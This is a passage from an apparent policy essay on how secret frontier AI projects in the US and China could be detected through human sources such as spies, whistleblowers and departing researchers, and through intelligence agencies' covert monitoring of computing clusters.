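People are also the hardest part of a secret project to hide. A frontier project needs experienced researchers, and competitors notice when well-known ones stop publishing or leave their jobs without explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers, interviews and accidental leaks as a highly feasible way to check for secret AI work, available within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI spreads false information and perhaps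 makes electronic communications less secure.

China's exit rules make it harder for foreigners to meet its leading researchers, while American researchers can travel and change jobs fairly freely. A secret American project is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to leak to journalists, but foreign spies also have more chances to approach its staff. During the Second World War, for example, Soviet intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project years before the American public did.

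The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign countries' AI computing power without those countries' help, which suggests it thinks the agencies are not doing enough yet. If the agencies found a secret cluster in China, the public might not hear about it, since an announcement could reveal how they found it. Chinese intelligence would have the same reason to keep quiet about an American one.
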